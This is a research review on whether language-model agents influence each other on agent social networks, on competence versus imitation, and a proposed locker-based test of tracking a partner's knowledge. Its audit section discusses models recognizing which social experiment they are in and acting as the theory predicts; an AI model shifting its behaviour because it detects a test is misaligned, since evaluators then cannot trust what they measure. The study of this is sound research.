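Li, Li and Zhou define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in a society of AI agents. The definition excludes changes that would have happened anyway and changes caused by outside events, such as when an agent starts writing about an election because one is under way.

Their data cover 290,251 posts from the site's first twelve days. To compare posts, they used a model that turns each one into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to posts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the posts are unrelated.

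Their first test asks whether agents write more of what earns upvotes. It takes, for example, ten consecutive posts by one agent and picks out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. Let $c_{\text{top}}$ and $c_{\text{bot}}$ be the average lists for these two groups, $c_{\text{now}}$ the average for all ten posts and $c_{\text{next}}$ the average for the following ten. With $d$ for distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the agent's net progress is

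$$NP = \left[d(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{bot}}) - d(c_{\text{now}}, c_{\text{bot}})\right] - \left[d(c_{\text{next}}, c_{\text{top}}) - d(c_{\text{now}}, c_{\text{top}})\right]$$

If the distance to the unpopular posts grows from 0.30 to 0.34 and the distance to the popular ones shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25, net progress is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. The positive value means the agent has moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones.

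The researchers then shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. This kept the texts and their order but broke the link between each post and its score. If votes guided the agents, the real values would tend to be higher than the shuffled ones. Instead, both sets centred on zero and overlapped almost completely.

This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because the votes gave agents little to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts in the first 40 days received no upvotes. If six of an agent's ten posts have a score of zero, the "worst three" are an arbitrary three of those six. The checklist also didn't tell agents to look up how their posts had done.

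The second test asks whether an agent's posts become more like a post it has commented on. If $v^*$ is the list for that post and $v_p$ the list for one of the agent's own posts, then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{p \in \text{after}} \cos(v_p, v^*) - \frac{1}{w}\sum_{p \in \text{before}} \cos(v_p, v^*)$$

where $w$ is the number of the agent's posts on each side of the comment, for example 20. An agent that comments on a post about chess and then writes more about chess gets a positive value. But many agents may take up chess on the same day for some other reason. Li, Li and Zhou therefore made the same calculation for random posts from that day on which the agent had not commented. Again, both sets of values centred on zero and largely overlapped.

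The control is good, but the test can miss real influence, since a person can learn something from a chess post without mentioning chess in their next twenty posts. Nobody knows how large the effect would be for people on Reddit, so a value near zero doesn't show that agents differ from them. The test also excludes most accounts, because a window of 20 posts on each side requires 40 and the average author had written 7.5.

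Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting leaders. They ranked accounts each day with PageRank, which gives a high score to accounts that attract comments from other high-scoring accounts. A few accounts stood out each day, but not the same ones from day to day. Li, Ma and colleagues found prominent hubs in data pooled over the first days, which is compatible with this result because pooled data show who received the most attention overall, not whether anyone kept it.

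In another check, Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking agents to recommend users or posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The researchers conclude that the agents lack a shared social memory. But in the week after 5 February, only 32% of all posts received any comment, so comments on 15 out of 45 may have been normal for the site.

### Comments without conversation

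An agent can respond to others without being changed by them for good, so it is worth asking whether Moltbook's comments have the more basic property of contingency. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, compared about 50,000 comments with the posts they appeared under. They removed common words such as "the" and calculated

$$J(c,p) = \frac{|c \cap p|}{|c \cup p|}$$

which is the number of words that the comment $c$ and the post $p$ share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. If the post contains "lobster", "memory", "backup" and "files" and the comment contains "memory", "backup" and "matters", they share two of five words, so $J = 0.4$. The researchers then subtracted the comment's average overlap with ten random posts. By this measure, 65% of comments had no distinctive vocabulary in common with their own post.

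Word overlap misses relevant comments that use different words from the post, such as "Congratulations!" under good news, so Shekkizhar and Earle also compared meanings. Of the 56% of comments that shared no words with their post, 29% were clearly related to it. That leaves about 40% of all comments unrelated on both measures, which is a fairer estimate than 65% but still very high.

Agents' comments were more relevant when they answered another comment. Only 27% of these replies shared no words with the comment above them. The agents that replied may have been unusually attentive, but the result shows that at least some accounts could hold a relevant exchange. However, only 5% of comments were replies to other comments.

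Reciprocity measures whether attention goes both ways. If $E$ is the number of one-way links, where one account has commented on another, and $M$ is the number of pairs linked in both directions, then

$$R = \frac{2M}{E}$$

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 links and 18,855 mutual pairs, so 3.3% of the links were reciprocated. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found 4.1% in the first nine days. For human platforms, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures from 22% to 60%. The comparison is rough, because the 22% is for follows on Twitter, which take one click. In 91.4% of the threads with comments, the post's author never commented, which is clearer evidence that conversation is missing. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads.

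Comment speed is easier to overinterpret, because it is weak evidence of whether a comment was a real response. Zhang and colleagues report that half of all first comments arrived within 16 seconds, and Zerhoudi and colleagues treat similar speeds as a sign that agents comment automatically, without reading. But if 10,000 agents visit every four hours at different times, one arrives about every 1.4 seconds on average, and a language model can read a short post almost at once.

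### Findings in favour of influence

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the site's first two weeks that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. If success encouraged posting, this share should be high, but the median was 25%.

A low share doesn't show that success discouraged posting either. If the best post is equally likely to be any of an agent's $n$ posts, the expected share afterwards is

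$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

which is 25% for two posts and 45% for ten. Feng and colleagues stress that the share was higher among popular accounts, but those accounts may simply have written more posts. Comparing each agent with the expected value for its own number of posts would correct for this.

Feng and colleagues also found that, among 3,528 agents, the average similarity between an agent's posts and its description of itself fell from 0.343 before its most upvoted post to 0.240 after it. They attribute the fall to the reward, but in an analysis that ignored rewards, similarity also fell over agents' first five days of activity. New agents often introduce themselves, in posts close to their descriptions, and then move on to other subjects. Splitting each agent's history at a random post might show a similar fall, so the study needs the kind of shuffled comparison that Li, Li and Zhou used.

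Feng and colleagues also found that 14.6% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 5.2% under other posts. This suggests that some comments depended on the post, though certain topics may attract hostility from everyone. The difference is evidence of a momentary response, not of socialization.

The strongest case for lasting influence comes from Chirper.ai, a site similar to X. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a person writes a short description of an agent, and the site runs the agent using several language models. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions, and chooses whether to post, search, reply or follow someone. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

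Hashemi and Macy first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow accounts whose posts already resembled their own. To separate homophily from influence, they measured how similar connected agents were as their connection aged. Similarity rose about sixfold in a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that had started without a description, so the descriptions can't explain it.

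However, all the agents on the site may have become more alike, whether connected or not. Hashemi and Macy found that a commercial detector recognized the posts as AI-written more and more easily over the year, which fits a general drift in style. The effect of a connection is what remains after subtracting the change among unconnected agents:

$$I = \left(S^{\text{late}}_{\text{linked}} - S^{\text{early}}_{\text{linked}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{late}}_{\text{unlinked}} - S^{\text{early}}_{\text{unlinked}}\right)$$

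Hashemi and Macy don't compare the rise in similarity among linked agents with the change among unlinked ones. If similarity rose sixfold among linked agents, from 0.10 to 0.60, and from 0.05 to 0.50 among unlinked ones, only 0.05 of the 0.50 rise among linked agents would be due to the link. Agents can also unfollow each other, so the pairs that remain after a year may be the ones that were most compatible. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive and the rise consistent with influence, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

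### Measures, memory and time

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| Study | Site and period | Possible source of influence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and Zhou | Moltbook, 12 days | Votes, or one post the agent commented on | Shuffled scores, or random posts from the same day | No measurable change |
| Feng and colleagues | Moltbook, 14 days | The agent's most upvoted post | The agent's earlier posts | Posts less like the agent's description |
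| Hashemi and Macy | Chirper.ai, about a year | A lasting connection | Agents without a description | Connected agents more alike |

The results conflict largely because the studies used different comparisons. Only Li, Li and Zhou compared the change with what would have happened without the votes or the comment, and they found no effect. The positive results might shrink or disappear under an equally strict comparison.

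The length of observation could also explain the difference. A sixfold rise in similarity over a year works out to about 6% in twelve days if the percentage rate is steady, or about 16% if similarity rises by the same amount each day. Either change would be easy to miss among posts as varied as Moltbook's, even if influence worked the same way on both sites.

The difference in memory supports the same conclusion. Chirper.ai gives every agent a record of what it has done, while Moltbook left this to each owner. Agents with a memory may therefore slowly grow alike over a year, while agents without a routine for recalling others may stay the same over two weeks. It is also possible that neither site socialized its agents. Hashemi and Macy's data should already contain the unconnected pairs needed to find out, so analyzing those data would be an easier next step than another study of Moltbook.

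### Telling agents from their owners

The conclusions of these studies all depend on who wrote the posts. By 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz had found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. From it they learned that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed. Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous accounts from those prompted by people. The method uses the heartbeat. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

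$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1 human-influenced. The results changed considerably between Ning Li's first version of the paper and a second one five days later:

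| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts required per account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The second version covers more days and ignores the timing of comments. It leaves out the 82% of authors who had written fewer than five posts, so the percentages don't describe the site as a whole.

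They may not describe the classified accounts very well either. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that a regular rhythm shows automation but objects that an irregular one doesn't prove a person was involved. An agent may react to a mention, its owner's laptop may be off, or it may decide not to post. The last possibility is easy to calculate. If an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts with probability $p$ each time, then

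$$CV = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71 and counts as unclear. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

Events on the site could raise an agent's score further. Moltbook shut down around the start of February, for 44 hours according to Li. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours would score 1.44. An agent with twenty four-hour gaps and then sixty half-hour gaps, after Moltbook changed the interval, would score 1.10. Unless the calculation corrects for such events, both agents would count as human-influenced even if nobody had prompted them. This may partly explain why the human-influenced share rose as the study grew longer.

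Li's main check on the method was the restart after the shutdown, when every agent needed new credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that human-operated accounts returned first, but contradicts this by attributing a high share of regular accounts on 3–6 February to agents on timers resuming before people did. In the first version, promotional wording was more common among irregular accounts, which supported the method, but the link disappeared in the second. Li had no accounts whose true status was known. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which adapts the measure to online markets, uses the more careful term "automation-consistent behavior".

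There is better evidence that people interfered on a large scale. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all on one day and often within seconds of each other. Two of these accounts also wrote 18% of the comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data. A script that comments everywhere can't adapt to anyone, so including it in an average makes agents look less responsive than they are.

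Interference can also produce false evidence of influence. An owner who sees that a post about consciousness did well may tell the agent to write another one. The agent's net progress would then be positive even though only the owner had responded to the votes. Li traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including a lobster-themed religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Researchers therefore can't cite these themes as the agents' own inventions, although the method is too weak to prove that people started them.

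Li, Li and Zhou overstate their case when they say that no humans take part in the interaction on Moltbook. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful: it acknowledges that its researchers didn't check whether the accounts were non-human, and it limits its conclusions to the text. Repeating the two socialization tests on only the accounts that post at regular intervals would be a modest improvement. If the results stayed near zero, prompting by owners would be a less likely explanation, although a person can also run a script on a timer.

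### Instructions and the limits of the site

Moltbook changed its instructions several times, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used these changes to examine how much of the agents' behaviour came from the instructions. A cap on new accounts cut their average first-day actions from 32.9 to 4.0, but the site can enforce such a cap, so the drop reveals little about the agents. The checklist redesigned around 1 March is more informative. It told agents to make replying to activity on their own posts their first priority, and to upvote whatever they enjoyed.

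Over the next four days, the share of threads in which the thread's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The second change is tiny in absolute terms, though Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasize that it is a relative increase of over 10%. Four days may have been too short to see an effect, and some agents may not have followed the new list. Still, the missing instruction was probably not the only reason agents so rarely talked to each other.

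The Moltbook results are good evidence that there was little conversation on the site in its first weeks, despite a huge number of accounts and comments. They can't show that language-model agents are unable to influence each other, because the site mixed unknown models, private prompts, scripts and human instructions, and its agents had no task that required a partner. Agents in the naming game had a reason to adapt because they earned points for matching their partners, whereas an agent on Moltbook could complete its checklist while ignoring every other account.

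## Telling social competence from surface imitation

An agent that ignores every other account on Moltbook may be unable to hold a conversation, or it may have had no reason to. Cognitive scientists separate these possibilities using the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. For example, an English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim".

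A tester who ignores the distinction can wrongly credit an ability because of a good performance, as people did with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The tester can also wrongly deny an ability because the test required something else as well. For example, babies expect objects to fall, and in psychologists' experiments they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Yet they drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, probably because they have poor control of their hands.

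Removing an obstacle to performance doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, and recommends similar "species-fair" comparisons for machines.

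Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers tend to doubt language models' successes but accept their failures as evidence that they lack the ability being tested. In one of their examples, people did better than language models at judging deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

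A model may also fail because it has no room to reason before answering, or because one mechanism interferes with another. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a type of addition but still made mistakes because answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

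Even a fair test may not show what an agent understands about its partner. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that the food-competition experiments by Hare and colleagues could not show that chimpanzees think about what others see or know. To conclude that a dominant chimpanzee knows where the food is, a subordinate must first notice that the dominant was there and facing the food. That observation is enough to predict that the dominant will go for the food, so assuming that the subordinate also has a concept of knowledge explains nothing more. Extra controls don't help if they also rely on behaviour that chimpanzees can observe.

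Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of test, in which a chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and finds that she cannot see, then puts on a blue one and finds that she can see through it. Later she meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg for food from either. She has never watched anyone act in these buckets, and she cannot tell from the colours alone what the wearer can see. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she is using her own experience to work out what someone else experiences.

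In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues reported a test based on this idea in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Apes that had looked through a barrier expected different behaviour from a person behind it than apes that had found it opaque, although both groups had watched the person do the same things. Dogs failed a related test, described in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

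Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, replies that Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism also applies to the bucket test. A chimpanzee might learn that she can't respond to things while wearing the red bucket, and apply this behavioural rule to others wearing it without having any concept of seeing. Andrews would instead test whether animals look for an explanation when someone behaves oddly. Some twenty years after first raising these problems, Povinelli had become much less hopeful that experiments could reveal such higher-order thinking in animals.

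An experimenter testing an artificial agent can exclude particular rules about behaviour as explanations, but probably not every possible one. The bucket test is still useful because it excludes anything the agent could have learned by watching others. It is also easier to control with a reinforcement-learning agent than with an ape, because the experimenter can know everything the agent has observed.

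### Four sources of imitation

Surface imitation can come from regularities in the test environment, memorized text, instructions that dictate the result, or recognition of the experiment, and each source requires a different control.

Regularities in the grid-world food competition let the agent use a shortcut, comparing positions. Adding walls would expose this shortcut, but renaming the objects would not, because the agent could still compare their positions.

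Remembered text can mislead a tester even when the model has never seen the test itself. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models 192 versions of a story in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In half of the versions the first character is away during the move and has a false belief. In the other half the character watches and has a true belief. The final sentence breaks off after either "thinks the book is in the" or "goes to get the book from the", and the researchers recorded which of the two places the model considered more likely to come next. The results for three sizes of the model OLMo 2, before any training to follow instructions, were:

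| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56.2% | 4.2% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 93.8% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 89.6% |
| 32 billion | 97.9% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 75.0% |

With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually gave the old location, whether or not the character had watched the move. A tester who used only that word and false-belief stories would find that the model got 93.8% right, more than the 83% that people scored on those stories. Over both kinds of story, the model averaged 56.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

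The researchers checked that the stories were not in OLMo 2's training data, so the model had not memorized the answers. They suggest it had learned that people tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong and "Alex knows" when Alex is right, so "thinks" by itself hints at a mistake. To test this, they measured how "thinks" changed the internal activity of an instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter version, then added that change while the model processed sentences without the word. The model then got more false beliefs right and more true beliefs wrong, as this explanation predicts.

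A tester could make either error with the 32-billion model. With "thinks", it scored nearly perfectly on false beliefs and worse than guessing on true ones. With "goes to get", it scored well above 50% on both, which suggests that it tracked, to some extent, what the character had seen. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind. People also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, so it would be unfair to expect a model to answer them all correctly. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes this bias more generally as scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

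A prompt can dictate a result directly, as when it tells agents to complement each other and the researcher then finds that they do. A subtler problem is that a model may recognize a famous experiment and act as the theory behind it predicts, without being asked to. This possibility was part of the dispute over whether agents in the naming game had worked out a convention or remembered one.

### An audit of simulated societies

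*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measures how common these problems are in simulations of groups. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers in which language-model agents act out social processes, such as the spread of rumours or the growth of friendships. The name comes from the initials of six principles:

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
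| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% |

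These percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge, so the auditors treat them as upper limits. Of all the studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest broke no principle that the auditors could check but omitted some necessary details.

To test unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to name the social phenomenon under study. The models were right 65.2% of the time. In a pilot review of 39 papers, models such as GPT-4o had been right 50.8% of the time. The auditors take the increase as a sign that the problem grows with ability. That is plausible, but the two sets of studies also differed. Confirming it would require testing the older models on the same 576 sets of instructions.

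Asking the question also alerts the model that it may be looking at a replication of a social experiment. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can recognize the experiment when asked, not that it did so while taking part or changed its behaviour as a result. Models recognized the experiment most often in textbook games. No study of bargaining over how to divide something met the unawareness principle, compared with 87.5% of studies of open-ended agent societies.

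The evidence on steering is less certain. The same six models judged whether each prompt pushed agents towards the expected result, and on average they flagged 50.6% of prompts. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' average agreement with human judges was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models often flagged personality descriptions that the human judges considered legitimate. Half is therefore a rough estimate of how many prompts steer agents.

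The realism principle matters for studies that use agents to learn about people. It matters much less for studies of the agents themselves, and the auditors exclude research on machine groups that need not resemble a human one. If identical agents settle on a shared word without copying it from their prompts, they have a convention, even if people would have chosen a different word. This claim doesn't require agents with varied profiles either, and using identical agents can make it easier to see what the interaction contributed.

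### Five experiments repeated

The auditors then repeated five experiments, first as published and then with a design that followed their principles:

| Experiment | Original design | Revised design | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | The instruction is gone | Final share of believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents read who likes whom and give a positive or negative opinion | Agents with personalities talk, then describe their opinions | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
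| Telephone game | Agents pass on a message "as accurately as possible" | The request for accuracy is gone | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Herd effect | An agent reads the others' answers | It learns their views in conversation | The agent changed its answer less often |
| Network growth | A newcomer sees how many friends everyone has | It talks to everyone before choosing friends | A few agents still became far more popular than the rest |

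The audit's results are more mixed than its conclusion that reported phenomena often vanish or reverse when the design improves. In the fake-news experiment, the share of believers fell by about two-fifths. The herd effect weakened, and the pattern of popularity remained. The telephone game came closest to a reversal, because the high accuracy of the original chains depended on asking for accuracy. There was no significant difference between chains without that request and chains told to be inaccurate, but the test may have been too imprecise to detect one.

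The fake-news result is the easiest to interpret because the main comparison removed a single instruction, which told agents to be biased. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and accepted the news, while those without it often said they wanted independent verification. The original experiment had therefore largely measured whether agents followed that instruction.

The social-balance experiment is based on a theory that people prefer consistent relationships, such as two friends sharing an enemy. In the original design, agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning, which is better evidence that they recognized it than if they had named it when asked. In the revised design, an agent with two friends who disliked each other usually stayed friends with both. The auditors tested some of their changes separately and attribute a 26-percentage-point drop to unawareness.

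However, the change that kept agents unaware also removed information. The original prompt told each agent how the other two felt about each other, while the revised design made agents infer this from a conversation. An agent that wrongly infers that its two friends get along has no inconsistency to fix. A cleaner test would give agents the same facts in both versions but disguise the theory in one, for example by describing trade agreements between ports.

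The auditors chose the five experiments from studies that broke the principles and had published complete code, so the results can't be used to estimate how many of the other studies would hold up. Four of the reproductions list their models, which are older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. To keep models from recognizing the experiments, the auditors suggest using ones trained only on historical text, which can't have read about later experiments. Such models could also help settle the dispute over the naming game, although they may be too weak for harder tasks.

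### Sixteen lockers

A good test needs construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability being tested. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of their construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

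The following design tests whether two agents can share hidden information while keeping track of what the other knows:

1. A program hides a parcel in one of sixteen lockers, which form four rows and four columns. It tells the row agent the row and the column agent the column.
2. The program moves the parcel one, two or three columns to the right, continuing from the first column after the fourth. The row agent learns how far the parcel moved, but not which column it was in.
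3. In half of the trials, the column agent watches the move and knows the new column. In the other half, it is away and knows only the old one. The row agent knows whether its partner was there.
4. The agents take turns to send two short messages each.
5. Each agent privately enters the number of a locker. The parcel comes out only if both numbers are right.

The prompt gives the agents these facts and the goal, but no advice about asking questions or checking what the partner knows. At first, the column agent should be a script that reports the last column it saw. The row agent's own success then depends on what it does with that report:

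| Row agent's strategy | Partner saw the move | Partner was away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a column | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Uses the column it hears | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always adds the move | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Adds the move only if the partner missed it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a test included only absent partners, an agent that always added the move would get a perfect score. Testing a model only on false beliefs is the same mistake. An agent can reach 25% without its partner and 50% without considering what its partner saw, so the 6.25% expected from picking one of sixteen lockers at random is too low a baseline.

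With a live column agent, the experimenter can test whether the row agent shares what it knows. A column agent that was absent when the parcel moved has no reason to ask about it, so it will reliably enter the right locker only if the row agent volunteers the news. The experimenter should record separately whether the row agent mentions the move and whether the column agent acts on the message. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text, with 200 trials each. Most didn't produce coherent non-verbal signals, and even when there were signals, their partners failed to act on them. A single score for the pair would have hidden one of these problems.

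The row agent could still fail for a reason that isn't social, such as miscounting when the parcel goes back to the first column. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such subsidiary skills separately. The experimenter can give one agent all the facts and ask it to name the locker. If it often names the wrong one, a low score in the main test doesn't show that it misunderstood its partner.

A version of the bucket test can use screens instead of the partner's absence. Before the trials, the row agent sits behind each of two screens with invented names and finds that it can see the lockers through only one. During the move, the column agent sits behind one of the screens. The program chooses anew for each run which screen is see-through, so the row agent cannot use remembered text to work out what its partner saw.

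### What the controls should change

Three agents could do equally well in the basic test. A competent agent works out what its partner knows. A memorizer has learned a typical solution, such as adding the move whenever the story says that the partner left. An instruction-follower has a prompt that spells out the same rule. Six controls help to tell them apart:

| Control | Competent agent | Memorizer | Instruction-follower |
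|---|---|---|---|
| Partner removed | Falls to 25% | Falls to 25%, unless it remembers where parcels tend to be | Falls to 25% |
| Partner replayed from another trial | Notices when its questions go unanswered, and asks again | Continues as usual | Continues, unless told to check |
| Partner swapped for one that counts columns from the right | Asks about the mismatch and adjusts | Enters the wrong locker | Enters the wrong locker, unless told how the partner counts |
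| New labels for rows and columns | Hardly changes | Fails if it relied on the familiar words | Hardly changes if the instruction uses the new labels |
| Roles reversed | Gives its column and accepts a correction | Does well only if it has learned this role too | Needs a new instruction |
| Task reworded so that the partner leaves but watches on a camera | Doesn't add the move | Adds the move | Adds the move if the rule mentions only leaving |

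Removing the partner resembles the Unsocial PPO control, the replay resembles the infant experiments with recorded mothers, and the swap is a form of cross-play. Removing the partner checks the test itself, because an agent that still scores well above 25% must be getting the column from a source other than the partner. It doesn't separate the three agents.

In the control where the partner counts columns from the right, the agents must see the result of each trial and play several in a row. Otherwise, the row agent may have no way to discover the mismatch. The partner should explain how it counts if asked. This control also follows Andrews's suggestion, because it tests whether an agent looks for an explanation when its partner seems to make no sense. An agent that keeps trusting the reports will be wrong every time, because no column has the same number counted from the left as from the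 right.

A well-instructed agent might pass most of these controls, so the experimenter should also delete the rule from its prompt, as the auditors did with the fake-news instruction. If success falls to 50%, the agent was relying on the rule for the part of the task that required tracking the partner's knowledge. This would show only that the agent doesn't track that knowledge unprompted, not that it is unable to.

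### Held-out cases and sample size

The basic test has only 96 combinations of row, column, move and presence, few enough for a reinforcement-learning agent to memorize. The experimenter should therefore keep some combinations, wordings and partners out of training. A six-by-six grid is a harder test of whether the agent learned the method, though it also lowers the chance level for an agent without a partner from one in four to one in six. For language models, a program can generate new labels and stories for each run, and the experimenter should keep some of them unpublished.

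Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The number of trials needed to detect a change from one success rate, $p_1$, to another, $p_2$, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

for each version of the test. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level. For a fall from 90% to 70%, it requires about 60 trials per version, so the basic test and six controls need about 420 trials for each model. Repeating one story 60 times is not enough, because the result may depend on the wording of that story.

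With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold and therefore more trials. When a control should make no difference, as with new labels, failing to find a difference proves little. With 54 successes in 60 trials, the true rate could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a fall would matter and report this range with the result.

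### When imitation generalizes

If an agent passed all these tests, the fact that it learned from examples of what people do would not be enough to dismiss its behaviour as imitation, since children also learn much of their social behaviour by copying others. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general the method is, regardless of where it came from or whether people use the same one. An agent that has learned a general method for addition is competent, even if no human adds that way, whereas an agent with a huge table of memorized sums is not, because it can't handle a new sum.

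This is a good answer for the locker task, but it doesn't justify a claim about social competence as a whole. Unlike addition, which has a clear set of cases, social situations vary without any obvious limit. An agent might track what its partner saw in every version of the task and still miss that the partner is joking, or embarrassed to ask for help. The tests would support the narrower claim that the agent keeps track of what a partner has seen and uses this to share information. They wouldn't settle Povinelli's question either, because a general enough rule about behaviour could produce the same choices.

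In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a character, so people can speak of the character's beliefs and goals without assuming that the model has its own. When a chatbot plays twenty questions, for example, it may give answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If someone repeatedly restarts the game from the same point and asks for the object, the chatbot may name a different one each time.

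An agent that is playing a role can still be competent, however. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but an actor who plays a chess champion and has to win real games must play good chess. The locker task is more like the chess games, because a character who merely sounds considerate won't find the parcel. The task also avoids the problem with twenty questions, because the program puts each agent's private information in that agent's prompt.

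The role-play view suggests another control. The experimenter could tell the row agent to play a selfish colleague who keeps information to itself. If the agent stops mentioning the move, its helpfulness depended on the character. If it still enters the right locker and mentions the move only when its partner was away, it has kept track of what the partner knows even while playing a selfish character.
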